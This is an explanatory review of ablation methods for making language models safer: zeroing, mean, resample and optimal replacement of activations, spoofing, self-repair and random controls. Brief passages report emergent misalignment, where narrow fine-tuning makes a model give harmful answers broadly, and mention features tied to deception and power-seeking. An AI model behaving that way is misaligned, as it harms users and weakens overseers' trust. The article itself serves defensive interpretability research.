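# Zeroing or replacing internal activations to make language models safer: effects on capability, coherence and generalisation

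## What does it mean to zero or replace an activation, and how is the damage measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can read and overwrite as it runs. Ablation means overwriting an activation so that it no longer carries its normal information. The technique comes from interpretability research, where people disable part of a network to learn what it does. Safety researchers use it to change how a model behaves. If a particular activation drives a model's harmful answers, replacing it should stop those answers, ideally while leaving the model as able as before to write fluent prose and solve equations.

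Zeroing or replacing an activation often damages something besides the behaviour it targets. The amount of damage depends on which activation is changed, what value replaces it, and whether the change is made during training or while the model is answering.

### What there is to ablate

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions. Leaving normalisation aside, if h is the vector that enters the layer:

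m = h + Attn(h)

k = m + MLP(m)

The vector k then enters the next layer. Neither step overwrites what came before, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Ablating a component changes its term in this sum. Later components then compute from the altered sum, so the effects are harder to predict than the change itself.

The attention step, Attn, moves information between token positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. Each number in the hidden layer is a neuron. *Weight Patching* (2026) expresses a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation multiplied by a fixed vector of weights,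 so setting the activation to zero removes exactly that contribution.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so zeroing a neuron to suppress one concept disturbs the others. Much of the research therefore targets directions in activation space instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode high-level concepts as directions or subspaces. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews this hypothesis at length and finds good support for the claim that some concepts are encoded this way, but much less for the claim that all are. A related hypothesis, superposition, holds that a network represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. If so, the directions must overlap, and removing one can disturb others.

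The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, did this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose residual vector has 2,560 entries. For harmful requests, they wrote 64 pairs that shared a sentence template and differed only in the phrase that made one request harmful. An illustrative pair asks for tutorials on picking a front-door lock and on drafting a weekly meal plan. They averaged the activations at the last token over the harmful requests, subtracted the average over the harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length one. When they took the harmful and harmless requests from unrelated datasets instead, the direction had a weaker effect on the model's refusals, probably because the averages also differed in ways unrelated to harm.

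Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only place where the model represents it. Even after the direction is completely removed, the model may still refuse through another mechanism.

Sparse features are a third kind of target. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns an activation vector h into a longer list of values. *MoRFI* (2026) gives the formula as z = α(W·h + b), where W and b are learned weights and α is a nonlinear function. The network is trained to keep most entries of z at zero and to rebuild h as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per entry. People can often label the active entries. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), researchers at Anthropic found millions of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, some related to deception and power-seeking, and changed the model's behaviour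 by holding chosen features at fixed values.

### What goes in the activation's place

Write a(x) for the normal value of an activation on the input x, and r for the value that replaces it.

Zero ablation sets r = 0. This is the simplest choice but a somewhat arbitrary one, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out. Mean ablation sets r to the average of a over a reference dataset. The appendix of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the activation into its average and its deviation from that average on a particular input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a neuron's activation averages 4 and is 4.3 on this input, zero ablation changes it by 4.3 and mean ablation by 0.3.

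The choice of reference dataset matters because mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the dataset and preserves whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes this point about resample ablation as well. Computing the mean over harmful requests alone would therefore put back the signal they share.

Resample ablation sets r = a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. One draw gives little information, so researchers feed the network many of these real activations and average the effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that this differs from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and feeds the network the result. The two methods can give quite different results in a nonlinear network.

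Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing an activation with the constant r that does the least harm. Optimal ablation chooses r to minimise the average of L(M(x; r), M(x)), where M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; r) is its output with the replacement in place, and L measures how far apart they are. No formula gives r directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

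All four of these methods are total ablation in Li and Janson's terms, because the replacement does not depend on the input x and so none of the original value gets through. Noise ablation in its common form, r = a(x) + ε with ε drawn from a Gaussian distribution, is only partial, because it adds noise to the original value without removing it. Dampening, r = α·a(x) with α between zero and one, is partial by design. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) dampened neurons linked to toxic text to keep some of the contextual signal flowing through the network.

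Clamping holds the activation at a constant, r = c, where c may be negative. Capping changes the activation only when it passes a limit τ. A ceiling sets r to the smaller of a(x) and τ, and a floor sets it to the larger. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a floor along a direction v associated with a model's ordinary helpful persona. The update h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0) raises the component along v to τ when it is below τ and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling.

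Any of these values can replace a single neuron, a sparse feature or the component of an activation vector h along a direction. For a direction v of length one, the component is the dot product h·v, and replacing it with a value r gives h′ = h − (h·v)v + r·v. With r = 0 this becomes projection, h′ = h − (h·v)v. If v does not have length one, the subtracted term needs dividing by the squared length of v. For a subspace, one subtracts the component along each of several mutually perpendicular directions that span it.

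For example, if h = (5, 0, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along v is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3.

| Replacement | New component along v | New vector | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (zero) | 0 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | 3 |
| Mean, if the mean is 1 | 1 | (3.8, −1.6, 2) | 2 |
| Resample, if the draw is −1 | −1 | (2.6, −3.2, 2) | 4 |
| Dampening by one half | 1.5 | (4.1, −1.2, 2) | 1.5 |
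| Clamping at −3 | −3 | (1.4, −4.8, 2) | 6 |
| Capping at 2 | 2 | (4.4, −0.8, 2) | 1 |

The second coordinate started at zero, and every one of these operations changed it, so removing a direction is different from switching off a neuron. If the three coordinates were neurons, switching off the first would give (0, 0, 2). This also brings the component along v to zero, but only because the second coordinate was zero. If h had been (5, 1, 2), switching off the first neuron would have left a component of 0.8 along v and erased everything else that neuron encoded.

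Clamping at −3 also moves this vector six times as far as capping at 2. A difference in results between the two methods could therefore come from the size of the change rather than the type of change, unless the experimenter controls for size.

### Three moments at which to act

The most direct intervention uses code attached to the model to overwrite the activation at run time, each time the model processes a token, leaving the weights unchanged. Sometimes the same effect can be built permanently into the weights without training. Suau and colleagues note that dampening a neuron before its nonlinear function is equivalent to multiplying one row of a weight matrix, and the matching bias, by the dampening factor α.

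A second approach puts the replacement into a training loss. The developer collects a forget set of harmful texts and a retain set of ordinary ones, and picks a representation target t, which may be a random vector, noise, or something unrelated to the original activation. A typical loss has two terms:

‖h_new(x_f) − t‖² + λ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

Here x_f comes from the forget set and x_r from the retain set, h_old and h_new are the activations before and after training, and λ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term moves the activations on harmful text towards the target, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their old values. After training, the new weights produce the altered activations by themselves, so there is no need to overwrite them. Training is less exact than projection, which removes a component on every input, because it only teaches the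 model to move its activations on texts like those in the two sets.

The third moment is during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Fine-tuning on a narrow stream of bad advice can make a model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) projected a four-dimensional subspace out of the residual stream on every forward pass during such fine-tuning, so the optimiser adjusted the weights of a model that could not use those directions. This approach aims to keep a bad disposition from forming, whereas the other two suppress one that the model already has.

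### Measuring what changed

The basic measure of harm is the rate of harmful answers the model gives to a fixed set of prompts. A classifier or a second language model, called the judge, usually labels the answers, and judges make mistakes. In *The Assistant Axis*, the judge agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 answers.

Perplexity is the easiest measure of damage to compute. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token of some ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. Perplexity is mainly useful for tracking changes within one model on one text, because scores vary widely between models. On the Wikipedia text that Suau and colleagues used, the untouched Mistral-7B scored 6.24 and the older GPT2-XL 29.07. Because the model is scored while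 reading human prose, perplexity doesn't capture how its own errors build up when it writes several paragraphs alone.

Benchmark accuracy covers some of the abilities that perplexity misses. *The Assistant Axis* uses four benchmarks, which test instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and picks its settings by the summed change in score. The sum is useful for ranking hundreds of settings, but a gain on one test can hide a loss on another.

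Over-refusal is the damage users would notice first. Itai and colleagues define an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable queries that the model declines. Evaluations should report this alongside the rate of harmful answers, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harm.

A model can have a low rate of harmful answers because it outputs gibberish, which is a particular problem when evaluating ablation. Suppose a model gives readable answers to 100 prompts, and 50 of them are harmful. After an ablation, only 20 answers are readable, and 10 of those are harmful. The rate of harmful answers has fallen from 50% to 10%, but half of the readable answers are still harmful, so the ablation has not selectively removed harmful behaviour.

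Researchers guard against this by scoring coherence separately. In a common protocol, reproduced with its prompts in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This keeps nonsense from counting as harm, but incoherent answers still lower the harm rate because they remain in the total. Nadaf saw this effect when adding the persona subspace to a healthy model in increasing doses. The measured misalignment rate rose to 45.4%, then fell at the next dose because most of the model's text had become incoherent. Among the answers that were still coherent at that dose, 87% were misaligned. Itai and colleagues flag every setting in which more than 10% of responses collapsed,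 for example into endless repetition.

### Why a random control is necessary

If an intervention reduces harm and preserves coherence but lowers accuracy by three points, the drop might come from losing the targeted concept, or it might come from making a change of that size at that place in the network, whatever was removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) warns that a fall in performance after projection may reflect a general distortion of the activation space. To test for this, researchers can repeat the intervention on something chosen at random. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses an early version of this control, which removes the same number of directions as the real intervention but selects them randomly. Suau and colleagues dampened random sets of neurons and found that perplexity got worse while toxicity barely changed, which is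 good evidence that the neurons they had targeted were related to toxicity.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zero a set of components that a task seems to rely on, and separately zero a random set with the same number of components of each type. They then divide the difference in accuracy between the two ablations by the intact model's accuracy. If the intact model scores 80%, and accuracy is 70% after the random ablation and 30% after the targeted one, the result is (70 − 30)/80, or 0.5.

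A control subspace can be matched to the target subspace by dimension or by the share of the activation's squared length it holds. Nadaf matched by dimension, comparing the persona subspace with a random one at the same layers and under the same operation, and the random one did not change misalignment. But a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional stream holds on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, and a subspace that the model actively uses may hold much more. Nadaf acknowledges that no control matched this share, and the result rests on a single random draw.

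Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a stricter test on image classifiers. Mean ablation of a block perturbs the residual stream. Their control adds the same perturbation at the same place but with its entries shuffled, which preserves its size but makes it unrelated to what the block computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled perturbations did almost equal damage, with an average difference within 0.05 percentage points of zero. In DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, the real ablation did as much as 4.2 points more damage. Few safety studies have a control this strict. In the worked example above, the equivalent control would shift h by 3 along an unrelated direction, which moves the vector as far as projection does.

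An intervention can do more damage than a random control without that damage being confined to the target. When Li and Subramani studied whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own components generally hurt the task more than ablating random ones. But under one of their two selection methods, it lowered performance on the task by only 0.7 points more than ablating the components selected for other tasks. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. An intervention can do more damage than a random control because it disrupts something that matters to everything the model does, and only testing on the benchmarks and the harmless requests will show that.

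## Why can replacing an activation do more, or less, than delete its information?

The damage caused by replacing an activation can overestimate or underestimate how much the model relied on the deleted information. The new value may itself disrupt later layers, which makes the damage too large, or later layers may compensate for the missing component, which makes it too small. Safety researchers face both problems because they use ablation to find the activations behind a behaviour as well as to suppress it.

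### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways overwriting an activation can worsen a model's output. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input, and spoofing introduces false information through the new value. Sometimes the new value fits a different input, so later layers process a sentence about Mary as if it were about John. In other cases, it conflicts with the rest of the residual stream. Later layers then receive a combination that never came up in training, so the model's output may be incoherent.

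Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. Normally it puts probability 1 on the correct label. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the ablation instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier puts probability 1 on the wrong label. They measure the loss by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, after deletion and infinite after inserting the wrong value.

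The usual replacement values can also spoof, as two invented components show. The first takes only the values 9 and 11, equally often. The model answers "yes" with probability σ(a − 10), where a is the component's value and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so the probability is 27% at 9 and 73% at 11. Replacing the component with its mean, 10, gives 50%, which is reasonable for a model that has lost the information. Replacing it with zero gives 0.005%. The model then answers "no" almost every time, although it never gave either answer a probability above 73% on normal inputs.

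The second component is always −1 or +1, equally often, so its mean is zero, a value it never takes. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability σ(3|a|), where a is the component's value. This probability is 95% for both values, so the answer doesn't depend on which one occurs. Mean ablation sets a to zero, which lowers the probability to 50%. All of this damage is spoofing, because the component carried no information that affected the answer.

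The table shows the average KL divergence between the original and the new answers.

| Replacement | Component with values 9 and 11 | Component with values −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.42 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Resample | 0.23 | 0 |
| Best constant | 0.11 | 0 |

Resampling does twice as much damage to the first component as using the mean, because half of the draws are the wrong value. It does no damage to the second, where either real value works equally well. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the activation. The second example doesn't meet the linearity condition because it takes an absolute value, and transformers don't meet it because every layer contains nonlinear functions.

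### The constant that does the least damage

A total ablation replaces an activation with a value A, fixed or random, that is statistically independent of the input X. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a lower expected loss than optimal ablation, which uses a constant a* as the replacement.

For any constant a, let g(a) be the average loss from putting a in the activation's place:

g(a) = E_X[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

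By definition, g(a*) is the smallest value that g takes. Now consider any other total ablation. Because A is independent of X, knowing that A happens to equal a says nothing about which input the model is processing, so the average loss in that case is simply g(a). The overall loss Δ is the average of these values over A, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it:

Δ = E_A[g(A)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

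The proof requires A and X to be independent, so it does not cover partial methods such as dampening, which can do less damage than replacing the activation with any constant.

Every total ablation removes all the information the activation carried about the input. If zero ablation does more damage than the optimal constant, the excess Δ − Δ_opt must therefore be due to spoofing. The true share of spoofing may be larger, since there may be no value that is neutral for later layers, and then even the optimal constant causes some spoofing. The optimal constant is guaranteed to do the least damage of any constant only on the distribution of inputs used to choose it. A constant chosen on short factual questions could do more damage than the mean in a long conversation.

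### How much of the measured damage is spoofing?

Li and Janson (2024) tested this on GPT-2-small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name ("John"). They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn, and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model.

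| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% from resampling and 67% from mean ablation. A researcher who used the total damage from zeroing these components to measure their importance would mostly have been measuring the effect of the zeros.

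The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names, so almost everything else stays consistent. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

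Resampling did badly here partly because the sentences had different structures, so an activation computed at a name in one sentence could replace one at a verb in another. On a second task, where every prompt followed the same template, resampling did relatively little damage. Safety evaluations use prompts that vary much more than those in either test set, so a randomly drawn activation will often be a poor fit for the prompt it is inserted into.

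GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards and the task needs only a one-word answer, so the exact percentages may not hold for a modern chat model writing several paragraphs. The result still shows that spoofing can account for most of the measured damage, which makes a single figure from zero ablation hard to interpret.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far interventions move activations from those that occur naturally. They tested three methods on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

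- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, in order to turn one condition into another.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of activation space that isolates one variable, and then swaps that part of the activation between two inputs.

Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the smallest average distance the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. All three methods gave a larger distance than the baseline, which was the distance between two sets of natural activations. The autoencoder result matters for anyone who clamps sparse features, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction shifts it before any feature has changed, unless one also adds back the reconstruction error.

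Grant and colleagues give a geometric argument that applies to resampling a single neuron, though they did not test zero or mean ablation. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Replacing the first neuron's value at the top of the disc with its value at the far right gives a point r to the right of the centre and r above it. That point is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, even though each neuron's value occurs naturally on its own. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes avoids this problem.

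Moving an activation outside its natural range does not always matter. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. More generally, Grant and colleagues treat a change as harmless for most purposes if it does not alter the output of the rest of the network. They add that this depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change with no effect on the final answer can still alter the intermediate steps, which matters when the researcher is trying to explain those steps.

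The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but that an intervention can switch on. In one worked example, a small network with three hidden units sorts vectors of four numbers into classes A and B. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. It outputs zero on all four natural inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now outputs 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising real members of class A.

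Such a change can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra number that represents the context. After the intervention, the same input gets the answer C once the context number passes 0.75, rather than 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. In a safety setting, it may not matter that a model reaches a harmless answer by an odd route, but it does matter if the model passes every test prompt and then behaves differently in an untested context. Grant and colleagues point out that checking every context is infeasible.

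They add a training loss to distributed alignment search that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the variables. In a language model of 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss reduced the divergence without lowering the method's accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, training only on a modified version of the loss reduced the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned alignment also transferred better to classes outside its training set.

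This is a partial solution. Keeping activations closer to natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and the loss does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence. The method also needs natural examples of the intended result, which a developer who wants to remove a concept altogether may not have. As another safeguard, Grant and colleagues mention moving an altered activation back into the region spanned by weighted averages of natural ones, which stops the third unit from switching on in their worked example. But that region can itself contain values that never occur naturally, such as zero for the component that takes only −1 and +1.

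### When the measured damage is too small

The name-completion task also provides the clearest example of the opposite error. Three attention heads in GPT-2-small, known as name movers, do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. The usual measure of success is the margin between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

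That evidence understates how much the name movers matter, because eight other heads, known as backup name movers, roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, when the name movers were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their ordinary outputs, the margin dropped by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

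When part of a model is ablated, later layers can partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the correct answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favours redundancy. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation for self-repair, as earlier researchers had suspected it was.

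In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads rather than a whole layer, and also found self-repair on ordinary training text. They compare a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and for some it exceeded the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

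Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Writing S′ for the factor after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive, for a head with nothing but this normalisation after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

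Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% difference in length offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Across several models, normalisation offset very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. In the head examined most closely, zero ablation shortened the stream on every token measured, mean ablation on 99% and resampling on 91%. Zero ablation can therefore overstate a component's importance through spoofing and understate it through normalisation, possibly in the same experiment.

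Another part comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

### Does the network react, or was the counterweight already there?

Two recent papers suggest that some self-repair comes from a process that runs all the time, rather than from the network detecting damage and responding to it. One of them, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream while a model processes ordinary text. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer through most of the network partly reversed what the layer before it had just added. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose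 it more strongly. Removing the output ended the opposition, and in many cases the next layer then added something similar to what was missing. This process cannot explain all self-repair, because the paper found no such pattern in GPT-2, which has the best-known backup heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that apparent repair is the release of an opposing effect that was already active in the intact model. They had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the two verdicts. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so the researchers could set a core neuron anywhere between its values on the two statements, or beyond them.

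They describe each setting as a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two statements and favours neither, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. If removing the core's signal switched on a backup, the backup's contribution should stay flat and then jump at some dose. Instead, the contributions of most later units followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

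Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the unit contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted results at intermediate doses well, with typical errors of 9% of a unit's range.

The dose scale also describes spoofing more precisely. In the example with values 9 and 11, mean ablation gives a dose of zero, which is what deletion should mean. For the half of inputs where the original value is 11, zero ablation gives a dose of −10, which reverses the signal and makes it ten times stronger. For the half where it is 9, the dose is +10, which makes the signal ten times stronger without reversing it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that someone who uses zero, mean or resample ablation does not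 choose the dose. It depends on the data and differs from one prompt to the next.

Their evidence covers a single task with a one-word answer, and the straight lines hold only for doses between −1 and 1. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, well below what Rushing and Nanda's results might suggest. The two figures are not directly comparable, because swapping a neuron between its true and false values does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does. But the counterweight account fits several of the older findings, including the neurons that stop subtracting when a head is removed and the backup name movers, which were already contributing 0.57 before the main heads were removed.

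On either account, ranking components by the damage from removing them one at a time will miss any that have a good backup. Optimal ablation does not help, because later layers can still compensate, so a component with a good backup would have a gap close to zero. If harmful answers continue after a developer ablates a component, the developer cannot tell from this alone whether the component was irrelevant or something else made up for its loss.

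Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backup components. They ablate every other candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the component of interest, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. In GPT-2-small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. On other mechanisms in GPT-2-small, the method's scores agreed only weakly with the repair they measured directly (average rank correlation 0.12), so the method is better at suggesting which components to ablate together than at showing that no backup exists.

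## When does the choice between zero, mean and sampled values change the result?

Several groups have run the same ablation with two or more replacement values, and many of their results hardly changed. The choice of value made a large difference mainly when researchers replaced most of a model's components at once. In one study, the choice barely affected the main result but more than tripled the damage from the random control. Li and Janson's experiments on single components of GPT-2-small suggest that every ablation result should depend heavily on the value, because most of the damage from zeros and means was spoofing (damage caused by the inserted value rather than by the loss of the original activation).

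On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, zero and mean ablation should agree when a unit's average activation is small compared with the gap between its normal values. Let m be the midpoint of the unit's values on a statement and on its partner, Δ the value on the partner minus the value on the statement, and ā the unit's average over the reference dataset. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ and mean ablation gives 2(m − ā)/Δ, so the two differ by 2ā/Δ. For a unit with values −0.9 and 1.1, the doses differ by 0.1, compared with 10 for the earlier unit with values 9 and 11.

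If a unit averages about zero on general text, replacing its activations with values sampled from that text amounts to zero ablation plus noise. Ahmad and colleagues add that units specialised for a task rarely have a resting activation of zero. The choice of replacement value may therefore matter for the units a developer most wants to remove.

### Units whose average is close to zero

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the parts of language models that handle grammar. They gave seven models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they picked the 1% of residual-stream entries whose activation size differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these entries and counted how often the model still gave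 the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points with zero ablation and 7.88 with mean ablation. The correlation between the drops from the two methods was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five models, the mean activations were around 0.0001 or less, so mean ablation was nearly the same as zero ablation. GPT-2's means often differ significantly from zero, which would explain its low correlation. The paper does not explain Gemma's lower correlation.

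This is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because of how the researchers computed the mean. They describe it as "the mean over the activations of all units in all layers", which may mean they gave every ablated unit the same number. Positive and negative averages would then cancel, leaving that number close to zero even if individual units had averages far from zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect with weights instead of activations. In Gemma-3-1B, replacing damaged weights with the average of their whole matrix gave almost the same results as setting them to zero, because that average was tiny. Using row or column averages instead made the generated text more variable.

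In the models tested by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the choice between zeroing and mean ablation affected the random control much more than the main result. Ablating the grammar units lowered scores by 7.61 points with zeroing and 7.88 with mean ablation. Ablating a random 1% of units lowered them by 1.68 points with zeroing but 5.82 with mean ablation. The extra damage from ablating grammar units rather than random ones therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1, a change that the grammar-unit results alone would not show. If the two operations are nearly identical in five of the models, most of this change must come from Gemma and GPT-2.

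The share of units removed had a similar effect on the random-unit control. Raising the share of zeroed units from 1% to 5% doubled the damage from zeroing grammar units, to 15.17 points. The damage from zeroing random units rose more than sevenfold, to 12.72 points, so most of the drop at 5% no longer had much to do with grammar.

### Removing a handful of attention heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a model needs for a particular skill. They zeroed random sets of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. They then removed the five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that seemed to matter most for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard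 deviation over repeated runs.

| Test | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Replacing activations with zero and replacing them with the mean give results that differ by no more than the variation between runs. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, so the chosen heads matter under either method.

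The small advantage for zero may arise because Bair and colleagues chose heads whose zeroing hurt the model. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) instead used mean ablation to choose heads for classifying sentiment in Indonesian and four other languages of Indonesia, and tried zero ablation only as a check. Averaged over the five languages, removing the heads reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 29.9% with mean ablation and 16.0% with zero ablation. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reductions were 37.3% and 34.6%. Nur'aini and colleagues call zero ablation the harsher method, but it reduced sentiment accuracy less in both models.

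In both papers, the more damaging replacement value was the one the researchers had used to find the attention heads. Two papers are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who locates harmful components with one value and suppresses them with another should check that the effect remains.

The replacement value can also change which heads a search finds. In a separate test on GPT-2-small, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, then checked whether the known backup heads ranked near the top. A backup head outranked a non-backup head 60% of the time with zeros, 69% with resampled values, 70% with Gaussian noise that matched each entry's mean and spread, and 75% with the mean. Their own method, which ablates each candidate twice, scored 94% to 97% with all four, so a better experimental design can matter more than the choice of value.

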